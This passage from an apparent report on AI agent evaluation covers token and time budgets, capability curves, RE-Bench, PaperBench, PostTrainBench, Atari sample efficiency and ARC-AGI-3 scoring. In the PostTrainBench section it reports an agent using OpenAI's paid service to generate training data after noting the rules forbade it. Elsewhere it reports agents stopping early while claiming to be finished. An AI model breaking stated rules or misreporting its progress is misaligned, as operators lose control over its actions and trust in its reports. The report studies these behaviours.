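| 1 million | 40% | 25% |
| 2.5 million | 42% | 33% |
| 10 million | 45% | 45% |
| 50 million | 48% | 59% |

An evaluator with a cap of 2.5 million tokens would rank A first by 9 points, and one with a cap of 50 million would rank B first by about 11. Both rankings would be correct. A is the better choice for someone limited to small runs, and B is more worrying if someone with a lot of compute could misuse it.

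*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) found reversals like this among four small and medium-sized open models. Each model had between 64 and 4,096 tokens to answer questions from three benchmarks. On school maths problems with a limit of 256 tokens, LLaMA-3.3 70B scored 62.4% and led, while GPT-OSS 20B scored 48.6%. With 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS led with 94.9%, and LLaMA-3.3 was no longer in the top two.

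Some of their other reversals are weaker. GPT-OSS also overtook LLaMA-3.3 on competition maths and graduate-level science at the largest budget, but the margins were small enough to be chance. With 512 tokens, the smallest model led on the science questions with 21.2% correct. Those questions normally have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. The smallest model probably led because it tends to finish quickly.

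Scores under the token cap often reflected brevity as much as ability. Qwen-3 32B, which writes long reasoning before it answers, had not finished answering 59.7% of the science questions by 4,096 tokens, and Guedes de Souza and Panisson counted every unfinished answer as wrong. GPT-OSS led on competition maths overall, but Qwen led on the problems that all four models finished. Guedes de Souza and Panisson consider both comparisons legitimate, since a user with a strict limit needs an answer within it.

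These were single answers of at most a few thousand tokens, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that use millions. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran two models on 161 agent tasks at three levels of reasoning effort, counting a task as passed only if the agent succeeded in all three of its runs. GPT-5.4 led at every level, but its pass rate rose only from 57.8% at the lowest effort to 60.2% at the highest, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 32.3% to 55.9%. A hypothetical third model that scored 45% at every level would rank above Gemini at the lowest effort and below it at the highest.

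The AI researcher Noam Brown has argued for replacing single scores with plots of performance against compute. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Brown says single scores obscure trends in capability and safety because longer reasoning, better scaffolds and teams of agents all raise results as compute increases. Brown also wants AI companies to account for realistic high-compute use in their preparedness frameworks, which are their policies for handling dangerous capabilities.

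A full plot isn't always necessary. METR notes that if the curve levels off at a fairly low budget, one score at a reasonable budget is enough. HealthBench in its single-run form is an example. But an evaluator has to test a few larger budgets to know that the curve has levelled off, and this year's models may keep improving at budgets where last year's levelled off.

### Whether training compute is a starting resource

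Every agent also starts a test with the results of its training, which may have used far more compute than any run will. Whether to count that compute depends on who is using the score. Someone choosing an agent to run a shop can leave it out, because the training is already paid for and comes with the model. For a developer comparing two ways of building a model, or a government that wants to limit training, it is one of the main resources.

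Training compute and inference compute can partly replace each other. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) studied this because a proposed international agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the ban would be weaker if developers could make up for less training by giving a model more tokens. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the best models with roughly ten times less training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models with more training compute reached with 111,300. The paper puts the tradeoff at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times as many tokens, but those two token counts differ by a factor of about 14.

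Both figures are approximate. The comparison uses whichever models were available, and those with more training compute may also have had better data or newer methods. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of compute, since a larger model usually does more computation per token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b activates 5.1 billion parameters for each token and gpt-oss-20b activates 3.6 billion, so the same number of tokens takes roughly 1.4 times as much compute on the larger model.

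Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often people use the model. Suppose a developer trains with 10²⁴ operations instead of 10²⁵, saving 9 × 10²⁴. If each run takes 2 × 10¹⁷ operations on the larger model and 14 times as many on the smaller one, the extra operations cancel out the saving after about 3.5 million runs. A popular model could pass that number quickly, but someone who wants one difficult result would still use far less compute in total.

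Epoch AI agrees that when a model can already solve a task, using more compute at test time often costs less than further training, but notes that training can let a model solve tasks that were previously out of reach at any budget. The amount of test-time compute needed to match a given amount of training also varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared the two gpt-oss models, the larger of which had nine times the training compute. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on a scientific coding test, but the smaller gained more on a customer-service test. Each model's gain per token on each test was estimated from only three settings of reasoning effort.

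Training also affects how much compute a model can use and still improve. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes gains up to the most compute a model used on any one training task from gains beyond that level, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. Models that can extrapolate are harder to test for dangerous abilities because their developers have never seen them work beyond that level.

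An evaluator can't vary the training compute of a finished model, and developers often don't publish it. It is probably best to record any reliable figure and leave the score unadjusted.

### The cost of a full curve

The obvious objection to capability curves is the amount of compute they need, most of which comes from the high token cap and from repeating every task several times. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) says that some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. Producing the curve adds little compute, since one set of runs with a cap of 50 million tokens also gives the result at every smaller budget.

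An evaluator can run fewer repeats without shortening any run. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool that keeps repeating the tasks whose results are still uncertain and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough. In a trial evaluation of 200 items with ten repeats each, the tool removed between 57% and 97% of the planned runs, depending on the settings, and reached equivalent overall conclusions. It stops less readily when success rates are close to zero, where a single success can matter a lot.

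Shorter runs would save more, but the evaluator has to forecast the rest of the curve. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) found that when an agent solves a particular task, it tends to do so at a similar point on the logarithmic token scale each time. An overall curve can therefore rise smoothly even though success on each task becomes likely within its own fairly narrow range of budgets. Using this pattern, the researchers could distinguish successive generations of models with just 20 runs, each capped at 1 million tokens. The full evaluation had 107 tasks, with five runs per task and a cap of 50 million tokens per run, so it could use over 1,300 times as many tokens.

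However, it is easier to tell two generations apart than to predict what the newer one will achieve. Jorgensen and colleagues found that the tasks a new model unlocks are hard to predict, and they conclude that evaluators will still need larger budgets. The agent that scored 40% with 1 million tokens and 45% with 2 million would reach 68% at 50 million if that line continued, but 57% if the curve levelled off at 10 million. Its scores at 1 and 2 million tokens are the same in both cases, so they can't show which will happen.

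Another way to save is to choose the budget with the lowest cost per success. AISI's March report explains that this cost is high for very small budgets, because few runs succeed, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that will fail anyway. The budget at the lowest point suits someone buying finished work, but it is a poor place to stop when testing for dangerous abilities. In that report, the agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped early could have recorded that the agents were unable to solve them. AISI now tests models at several budgets and keeps the largest for its hardest tasks. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each evaluation by checking whether more compute still lets the model solve new tasks.

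## Adjusting for time

A time limit restricts an agent differently from a token cap. An agent waiting on a five-hour training job uses almost no tokens, while one reading a large codebase can use millions in minutes. Evaluators also measure time in several ways. Suppose three copies of an agent work side by side for two hours to run a simulated shop for a year. Each copy spends half an hour of those two hours waiting for programs to finish, and a skilled person would need 40 hours for the same job.

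| Clock | What it counts | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Time on an ordinary clock, from start to finish | 2 hours |
| Active working time | Time spent working, added up over all copies | 4.5 hours |
| Simulated time | Time that passes inside the test | 365 days |
| Skilled-human time | Time a skilled person would need for the task | 40 hours |

Elapsed time matters to someone with a deadline, while active working time is a closer measure of labour. Simulated time determines how long an investment has to pay off, which mattered a lot when CEO-Bench cut its simulation from 500 days to 50. Skilled-human time measures the size of the task and is the unit of METR's time horizon.

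No fixed rate converts one clock into another. In the example, the agents are 20 times as fast as the person by elapsed time but only about nine times as fast by active working time. The simulated year is not useful for either comparison because the designer decides how quickly it passes.

### Equal hours, unequal effort

Two agents with the same number of hours can do very different amounts of work. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to ten hours on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor to train a small, unfinished language model to do better on a chosen benchmark. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.1 Codex Max used about 1 million tokens per run in four hours, and GPT-5.3 Codex used 10.6 million in 53 minutes. GPT-5.3 Codex therefore used roughly 50 times as many tokens per hour, although some of the gap may come from how the logs count repeated input. GPT-5.1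 Codex Max scored higher, with 19.7% against 13.8%.

Most of a run's time can also be spent on the processor's work rather than the agent's. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 started training on about 203,000 examples, and the job timed out after nearly six hours with 38% of the work done. The agent then cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished training, and eventually raised the small model's programming score from 0% to 37.3%. The run lasted 9 hours 20 minutes, but Opus cost only $4.62. A faster agent would still have waited nearly six hours for the failed job, but one that estimated the training time first could have avoided it.

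### How RE-Bench's ranking changed with time

METR published RE-Bench in 2024 to compare agents with people on open-ended AI research. It has seven tasks, each of which takes a skilled person several hours, and METR had human experts attempt them. Each task comes with a working but weak starting solution, which scores 0, and a human-written reference solution scores 1. On one task, the starting program takes 300 seconds to fine-tune a model and the reference takes 94.

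Agents scored higher than people when both had little time, but people overtook them when both had more. If an evaluator had tested only one time budget, its length would have determined whether agents or people appeared better at this research.

The result also depends on how an agent divides its hours. METR's method allows the agent to split a total budget into several attempts and keep the best result. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a version that splits 32 hours into 16 two-hour attempts. As with tokens, splitting the total gives the agent more fresh starts but less time to build on each.

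METR researchers had expected agents such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to stop improving on RE-Bench fairly soon. In a later blog post, *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs ...*, joelbkr recalls that the agents' scores kept rising with more attempts. Single attempts did typically level off. But on most of the tasks the agent can see its score as it works, so a scaffold could run many short attempts in sequence and submit the best. One task, an experiment on how to scale up a model, hides the score. The agent would have no way to pick its best attempt on that task, so Google DeepMind uses the average over all attempts.

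Sixteen two-hour attempts take 32 hours in sequence but two hours in parallel on 16 machines. One person can't make several attempts at once, though a team could. A person who starts again also remembers what failed, but a fresh copy of an agent has no record of earlier attempts unless the scaffold passes on notes.

Newer models do much better. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives that model an average of 1.27 on RE-Bench, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, so both beat the reference solutions on average. On the fine-tuning task, Gemini 3.1 Pro got the time down to 47 seconds, half the reference solution's time. However, the reference is one fixed solution rather than the best people could do in 32 hours, so we can't tell from an average above 1 whether people would still overtake the agent given enough time.

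### The case for giving agents more labour

The same METR post argues that many benchmarks understate what agents can do because they don't allow "adequate" labour. By this, joelbkr means letting an agent use tokens until its performance levels off or, if cost matters, until the run has cost more than paying a person to do the same task. One example is WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems. Its author estimates that each would take a person a few hours and cost hundreds of dollars, but an agent's run costs at most a few dollars. The post predicts that recent models would do much better with a comparable budget and might saturate the benchmark.

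That prediction is plausible, but nobody had tested it when the post appeared. The post also acknowledges that METR doesn't know which tasks stop benefiting from more tokens. It suggests that large projects with separable parts benefit more, as do experiments that reward trying many options that each take few resources. Some scores might not rise, since longer single runs added almost nothing in the HealthBench results described earlier.

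The two definitions of "adequate" can also give very different budgets. An agent might stop improving after $5 on a task that would cost $500 to have a person do, or it might still be improving at $5,000. If it is still improving, the first definition sets no practical limit, so the evaluator has to use the cost of a person or what a real user would spend instead. For such decisions, the post recommends comparing total cost rather than hours.

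### PaperBench and the 48-hour human attempts

PaperBench is one of the post's main examples because people had four times as long as the agents. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without the original code, in at most 12 hours per paper. Eight people who had or were working towards a doctorate in machine learning attempted four of the papers, with up to 48 hours per attempt. On the three papers with a full 48-hour human attempt, people scored 41.4% and OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%.

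The extra hours don't seem to explain that gap. Starace and colleagues also ran o1 for 36 hours and graded its work after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours. It led at first, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and people were ahead after 24 hours. So quadrupling o1's original limit would probably have changed little. According to the METR post, the shorter limit may have been reasonable for the models of the time, but those of April 2026 should make better use of a longer one.

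The comparison also favoured people because the human score is the best of three attempts, while o1's curve averages three runs. Three people tried each paper, and after a week only the one who had made the most progress continued.

The 48 hours, which participants recorded on timesheets, also include time when their machines ran experiments unattended, such as overnight. Participants worked part-time over as much as four weeks, so they could think about the problem between sessions without using up any of their hours. An agent working continuously has no such breaks. Participants could also use AI assistants, so their scores may partly reflect help from ChatGPT.

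### When an agent stops before its limit

Like a higher token cap, a longer time limit helps only an agent that was still working when it reached the old limit. On PaperBench, most models often stopped early, claiming that they had finished or had hit a problem they couldn't solve. Starace and colleagues then built a second scaffold that removed the option to stop and prompted the agent to work in small steps.

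| Agent | Can stop early, 12 hours | Can't stop early, 12 hours | Can't stop early, 36 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% | 26.0% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% | – |

For o1, the new scaffold added 11.2 points, and tripling the time limit added only 1.6 more. An evaluator who had only raised the limit in the first scaffold might have missed nearly all the improvement. But the instructions changed along with the option to stop, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower with the new scaffold, and Starace and colleagues suspect that the new instructions suited OpenAI's models better.

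Early stopping was also common on PostTrainBench. According to the METR post, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of the GPT-5 Codex models stopped after an average of about two to four of their ten hours. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit, but dropped the experiment because agents often stopped well before ten hours. Time did affect scores at shorter limits. Agents averaged about 10–12% after one hour, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models. Opus 4.5 levelled off at around five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving up to ten.

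Within each scaffold, agents that ran for longer tended to score higher. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that using the full ten hours could raise scores, and they may be right. But a better agent may also run for longer because it generates more ideas worth trying. When Rank and colleagues raised the reasoning effort, GPT-5.3 Codex took nearly twice as long and improved by 4 points, whereas GPT-5.1 Codex Max took about a third longer and scored 2.5 points lower.

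The limit has remained at ten hours for newer agents. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with the 23.2% that Rank and colleagues found for Opus 4.6. We can't tell from these scores alone whether the newer agent worked better or just longer. Both are below the 51.1% scored by the developers' own finished versions, but developers use thousands of processor hours on those versions and train them for many purposes, not one benchmark.

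Whether to prevent early stopping depends on the purpose of the test. Knowing when to stop is useful in ordinary work, and agents in *OWE-Bench* have to decide this for themselves. Someone testing for dangerous abilities should relaunch agents that stop, because a determined user would do the same.

Agents can also behave differently when they run for longer. In one PostTrainBench run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted after about two and a half hours that the rules forbade it to generate training data with OpenAI's paid service. After several more hours of failed training, it used the service for this anyway, which a two-hour test would not have shown. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text the model could read.

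### What a four-minute limit measures

Some evaluators set limits in minutes rather than hours. *TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) gave ten open-weight models 4, 10 and 20 minutes on four prediction tasks from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, including predicting which customers would leave a bank. Pinchuk tested several limits because a "fast baseline" and "iterative improvement" are different capabilities. In four minutes, an agent can perhaps read the files, train one standard model and save its predictions in the right format. In 20 minutes, it has more time to compare approaches and fix mistakes.

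Under a short time limit, the score also depends on how fast the model's provider generates text. At 50 tokens per second, a model can write at most 12,000 tokens in 240 seconds, and at 200 tokens per second it can write 48,000. The same model could therefore score differently on a faster server.

The strongest model, MiniMax-M2.1, gained little from extra time on a foot-traffic forecasting task. Its median error fell by 2% between the shortest and longest limits, and most of that gain came by 600 seconds. Across all models and tasks, 23 of 40 curves never got worse as the limit rose. If the three results on each curve were in random order, we would expect only about seven such curves, so extra time probably helped overall. The other 17 curves got worse at some point, but five runs per point are too few to tell whether those drops are real.

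Two features of the method make the effect of time harder to judge. The instructions for the 1,200-second runs steered agents towards XGBoost, a popular method for data in tables, so some of the gain may come from that advice. The medians include only successful runs, so an agent that often ran out of time can still have a good median, although Pinchuk reports success rates separately.

The third is the common scale, which gives the best model at each time limit a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. Suppose three models have raw scores of 60, 70 and 80 at one limit. At the next limit, the weakest model's score falls to 40 and the others stay the same. The average scaled score rises from 0.50 to 0.58, even though no model improved. To measure the effect of time, an evaluator should compare raw scores or keep the same zero point and ceiling at every limit.

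### Setting a time limit

An evaluator could set a limit as follows.

1. Choose the clock that fits the question, and fix the hardware and the number of copies. *NatureBench* gives agents four hours on every task, but 17 of its 90 tasks come with a more powerful graphics processor, so an hour doesn't buy the same amount of computing throughout.
2. Time the slowest necessary step in a trial run, then allow for several rounds of it. *AutoLab* (2026) sets limits of 2 to 12 hours and uses small models in some training tasks so that agents can try more than once. In *NatureBench*, an insufficient compute budget accounted for 24.4% of failures, which suggests that some of its tasks need more time or better hardware.
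3. Tell the agent its limit and let it check the time remaining. Keep the other instructions the same at every limit.
4. Pause the clock while the evaluator's own system scores a submission, as *NatureBench* does. If scoring takes six minutes and an agent submits 20 times, it would otherwise lose two hours. Time spent on the agent's own tests should still count.
5. Save the agent's work at several checkpoints, such as 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours, and score the copies afterwards. State whether each score is for the latest version or the best so far. Because an agent may plan differently when it knows that time is short, run at least one of the shorter limits separately as well.
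6. Record why each run ended. If many runs reached the limit, try a longer one. If many agents stopped by choice, try relaunching them or changing the scaffold.
7. Check the limit again when better models appear. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) capped its agents at one hour on a version of PaperBench because earlier agents had gained little after that. This saved money, but a newer agent that kept improving for ten hours would look no better under that cap than one that stopped improving after the first.

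## Counting the experience an agent needs: measures from reinforcement learning

A longer time limit helps an agent partly by letting it try more things, but neither elapsed time nor a token count shows how many tries it needed. A shop that tests one new price a week gets 52 results a year, however fast its agent thinks. Reinforcement learning researchers have long counted such tries.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. The environment might be a video game, for example, and the rewards the points scored. Each action and its result is a sample of experience, and some well-known systems needed a huge number of samples. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a person would have to play for tens of thousands of years to gather as much experience as AlphaGo, DeepMind's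 Go-playing system.

### Sample efficiency, learning curves and regret

An agent is more sample-efficient if it needs less interaction with an environment to reach a given level of performance. An evaluator can fix the level and count the samples needed to reach it, or fix a small number of samples and compare performance, as *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) does. Each method uses one point on the learning curve, which plots performance against experience.

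Two other measures use the whole learning curve. The area under the curve adds up the agent's performance at every stage, and regret adds up how far that performance fell short of the best attainable. Suppose a shop could earn $100 a week with the best prices, and two agents spend five weeks learning what to charge.

| Agent | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
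| A | $40 | $80 | $80 | $80 | $80 | $360 | $140 |
| B | $0 | $20 | $40 | $60 | $80 | $200 | $300 |

The agents tie if the evaluator looks only at the last week. But A reached $80 three weeks sooner, and B's slower learning cost the shop $160. That loss matters if the agent learns in a real shop, but hardly matters if it learns in a simulator before it starts work.

Here the total and the regret contain the same information, because the best possible total is always $500. Regret is more useful for comparing shops with different potential, but the evaluator has to know each shop's best attainable profit, which is rarely possible outside a simulation.

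Both measures also depend on when the evaluator stops counting. Suppose a third agent experiments boldly and earns $0, $0 and $20 in its first three weeks. It then finds the best prices and earns $100 a week. After five weeks it has made $220, well behind A. If both keep earning at their latest rate, it catches up with A in week 12 and leads from then on.

### Two hours of Atari

Atari 2600 video games became a standard test of these agents. Raw scores from different games are not comparable, so researchers convert them to human-normalized scores, using the baseline-and-ceiling formula from earlier with random play as 0% and a human player's score as 100%.

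*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists reference scores for Breakout of 1.7 points for random play and 30.5 for a professional human tester. An agent that earns 16.1 points is halfway between the two, so it scores 50%.

This formula doesn't account for how long the agent or the human testers practiced. DeepMind's DQN agent learned from 200 million frames per game, or about 925 hours of play, while the human testers had about two hours. In 2019 Kaiser and colleagues introduced Atari 100k, which gives agents roughly the same amount of practice as the testers. An agent can take 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so at 60 frames a second the agent gets 111 minutes of play per game.

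Averages over the games can mislead. *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency* (2020) gives the scores of SimPLe, the agent that Kaiser and colleagues introduced with the test. SimPLe scored 197% in Crazy Climber, 188% in Boxing and 0.01% in Private Eye. Over 23 of the games its mean was 38%, but its median was under 10%, and three games contributed more than half of the total. The median can also mislead, because an agent's scores could drop to zero in nearly half of the games without changing it.

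Many researchers now report the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of all runs. Averaging the middle 11 of SimPLe's 23 games gives about 14%. Schwarzer and colleagues' agent, BBF, scored above the human level on this measure in 2023. Because the measure discards the lowest quarter of runs, BBF could pass 100% and still play some games badly.

Reaching human level in every game takes far more practice. The agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) beat the human benchmark in all 57 games of a larger set after 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. Its predecessor, Agent57, had needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years. The practice needed to reach "human-level" performance depends heavily on whether the term refers to typical games (two hours) or to all of them (75 days), although these two figures come from different agents and sets of games.

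Agents can also use more compute to learn from less experience. BBF stores its past play and learns from it repeatedly, making eight learning updates for every action. DQN made one update for every four actions, so BBF made 32 times as many updates per action, and its network was much larger. The extra compute is worthwhile when experience is hard to collect, but an Atari simulator can generate more with very little compute.

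*Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) proposes dividing an agent's score by the number of frames it trained on. This ratio can favour very short training, just as dividing success by tokens favours small budgets.

Atari 100k remains in use. *From Observations to Events* (2026), for example, reports the mean, median and interquartile mean with confidence intervals. The comparison with people was never quite equal, because someone playing Breakout for the first time already knows that balls bounce, whereas BBF had to learn it from the screen.

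### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, proposed a way to account for this head start. Chollet argued that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can "buy" it with unlimited training data or by building in the answers. His definition instead measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In outline, each task contributes

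skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the result is an average over the chosen tasks, weighted by how much we value each one. Priors are what the system knows about the task at the start. Generalization difficulty is how far the test requires something other than what worked in practice. It is zero if the simplest solution to the practice problems also passes the test.

Chollet defines these quantities using the length of the shortest computer program that does a job. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task is 1,000 bits long and the system already contains 400 of those bits, so its priors are 0.4. If one lesson supplies the other 600 bits and the system absorbs them immediately, its experience is 0.6 and the denominator is 1.0. A slower system that absorbs nothing until it has had the same lesson three times has an experience of 1.8 and a denominator of 2.2.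 With equal skill on the same task, its score is about 45% of the fast system's.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program and nobody can list everything relevant that a language model learned in training. The boundary between priors and experience is also a matter of choice. Pretraining is experience from the developer's point of view, but it is part of the priors if experience is counted only from the start of the test.

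Chollet's practical answer was to design tasks that need little prior knowledge. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. The puzzles assume only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as basic ideas about objects, numbers and geometry. This design helps only while the puzzles are unfamiliar. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it the numbering or mentioned ARC. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, concludes that ARC data was well represented in the model's training.

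Another approach is to subtract what the model could already do. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) give an agent a stream of puzzles in which the same rules return later with new grids. The agent gets one penalty point for each wrong answer or requested example, and 16 for an unsolved puzzle. They then rerun the agent with its memory wiped before every puzzle. Suppose the agent gets 60% of the possible penalty points when its memory is wiped and 50% when it keeps its memory, while an agent with perfect memory would get 20%. Memory has then reduced the agent's penalty by 10 of a possible 40 percentage points, so it has learned 25% of what it could.

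By this kind of measure, the small model Qwen3.5-9B learned almost nothing from keeping notes. On new puzzles with familiar rules, it used 1% more resources than the wiped agent when it kept notes, and 37% less when it simply stored the examples it had obtained. Updating the model's weights saved 57% on these puzzles and 29% on puzzles with rules it had not seen. But that training had the model imitate a stronger one with expert guidance, so part of the gain came from a teacher rather than the model's own experience.

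*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test that controls for prior knowledge may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Such controls make the tasks narrower, so a high score is weaker evidence about work that depends on knowledge, such as running a shop.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the static puzzles with 135 unfamiliar games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, depending on the game. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and the rest are private and harder.

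The foundation had about ten members of the public try each game, and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. An agent's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with these first-time players. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the score for each completed level as

level score = (human actions ÷ agent actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An unfinished level scores zero. The human figure is the median action count among people who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle counts if an even number of people completed it. Squaring the ratio of human to agent actions increases the penalty for inefficiency, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human figure scores 25% instead of 50%. The formula in the foundation's paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 132%, but the paper's text gives the maximum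 as 115%. *VISTA* (2026), which used the official scorer, also applies the cap after squaring.

Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose an agent completes five of a game's six levels.

| Level | Human actions | Agent actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 | 1.15 (capped from 1.44) | 3 | 3.45 |
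| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 60 | Not completed | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 9.51 and the weights to 21, so the game score is 45%. A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed. Here that is 15 ÷ 21, or 71%, so the cap doesn't change the score. Without squaring, the agent would have scored 55%. The overall result is the average of the scores for all the games.

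To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. It calls the effect on scores negligible, since the agent could earn at most 4% on that level. But the levels come in order, so an agent stopped on level 2 presumably can't attempt the later ones, which make up most of the total score.

### From the second-best player to the median

The human figure was originally the number of actions the second-best player took. On 14 April 2026 the foundation changed it to the median and raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. If six people finish a level in 12, 15, 20, 22, 30 and 45 actions, an agent that takes 22 would have scored 46% against the second-best player and now scores 100%.

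ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the changes. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice made the lowest action count impossible to reach, so a very tight baseline partly measured luck. Under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still couldn't get 100%, because high scores on the other levels couldn't make up for the low one. The changes raised scores for people and AI by about half a percentage point.

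Even the new baseline is stricter than "median" suggests, because it leaves out everyone who failed the level. In one public game, only two of the 14 people who tried it finished, so the baseline for the last level presumably comes from the slower of the two. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

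momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure that would produce it. The criticism is partly right. The 100% says that some people can finish each game, and the 1% combines completion with efficiency, so the two figures are not on the same scale. The fairer comparison in March was about 48% for people on the public games with under 1% for AI on the harder private ones. That gap is still very large.

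### The climb from under 1%

ARC Prize's *Results* lists the later scores on the private games. The March figure comes from the foundation's paper.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

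Part of the jump in September came from a different scaffold, since GPT-6 Astra's best score with the standard scaffold was 62.7%. Many smaller models are still near the bottom, including Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 2.82% in October.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even when the AI finished a game.

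Earlier failures fit this account. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) summarises an analysis of 160 recorded games, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 identified what individual actions did but didn't combine these observations into a working theory of the game. Opus tended to commit to a wrong theory, and GPT-5.5 failed to settle on one. Most of the rise in scores may therefore come from models becoming able to work out the rules, rather than from a gradual reduction in the number of moves they use.

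The scale no longer separates the best agents. An agent that uses 7% fewer actions than the baseline reaches the cap on a level, as does one that uses half as many. momom2's complaint that the measure hides superhuman play matters much more now than it did in March. *VISTA* also reports total actions so readers can distinguish runs with the same score.

### What an action count leaves out

Only moves that affect the game count as actions. Reasoning, tool calls and the model's private retries don't count, although restarting a level counts as one action, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains. An agent that uses 10 million reasoning tokens before a move therefore gets the same score as one that uses 1,000 and makes the same move.

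Action efficiency measures data fairly well but doesn't measure compute, although the foundation's paper says it covers data, time, compute and risk in a single number. Astra's run at maximum effort with the second scaffold cost $17,332 for the 55 games, or about $315 a game, and none of that affected its score. The foundation plots the cost of each run beside its score, which is better than combining both in one number.

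If the score doesn't count computation, an agent can replace real moves with simulated ones. In DREAMTEAM, the system from *Workspace Optimization*, several models write a program that imitates the game, test it against past moves, and try out plans in it before acting. The system can use up to 250,000 tokens per decision, and each decision can cover up to 20 moves. Built from Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, it scored 38% on the public games. Both models scored under 1% with the standard scaffold on the private games, though those are harder. The human testers could also think between moves, but they had at most 30 minutes per game and no computer to run simulations.

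The count also leaves out practice before the test. A model trained on thousands of similar games would need few actions in a new one. The foundation tries to exclude systems prepared specifically for ARC-AGI-3 from its official results, but it can't inspect everything a company used in training. Needing fewer actions than a person is therefore strong evidence that Astra can master new games of this type quickly, but weaker evidence that it learns any unfamiliar task as efficiently as people do.

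Counting actions also gives every action the same weight. A bad move in one of these games usually wastes a turn, but one bad order in a business can end the run. OpenAI notes that models aren't told how they will be scored, so an agent that experiments freely may be acting sensibly, given that its only instruction is to win.

### When real trials are scarce

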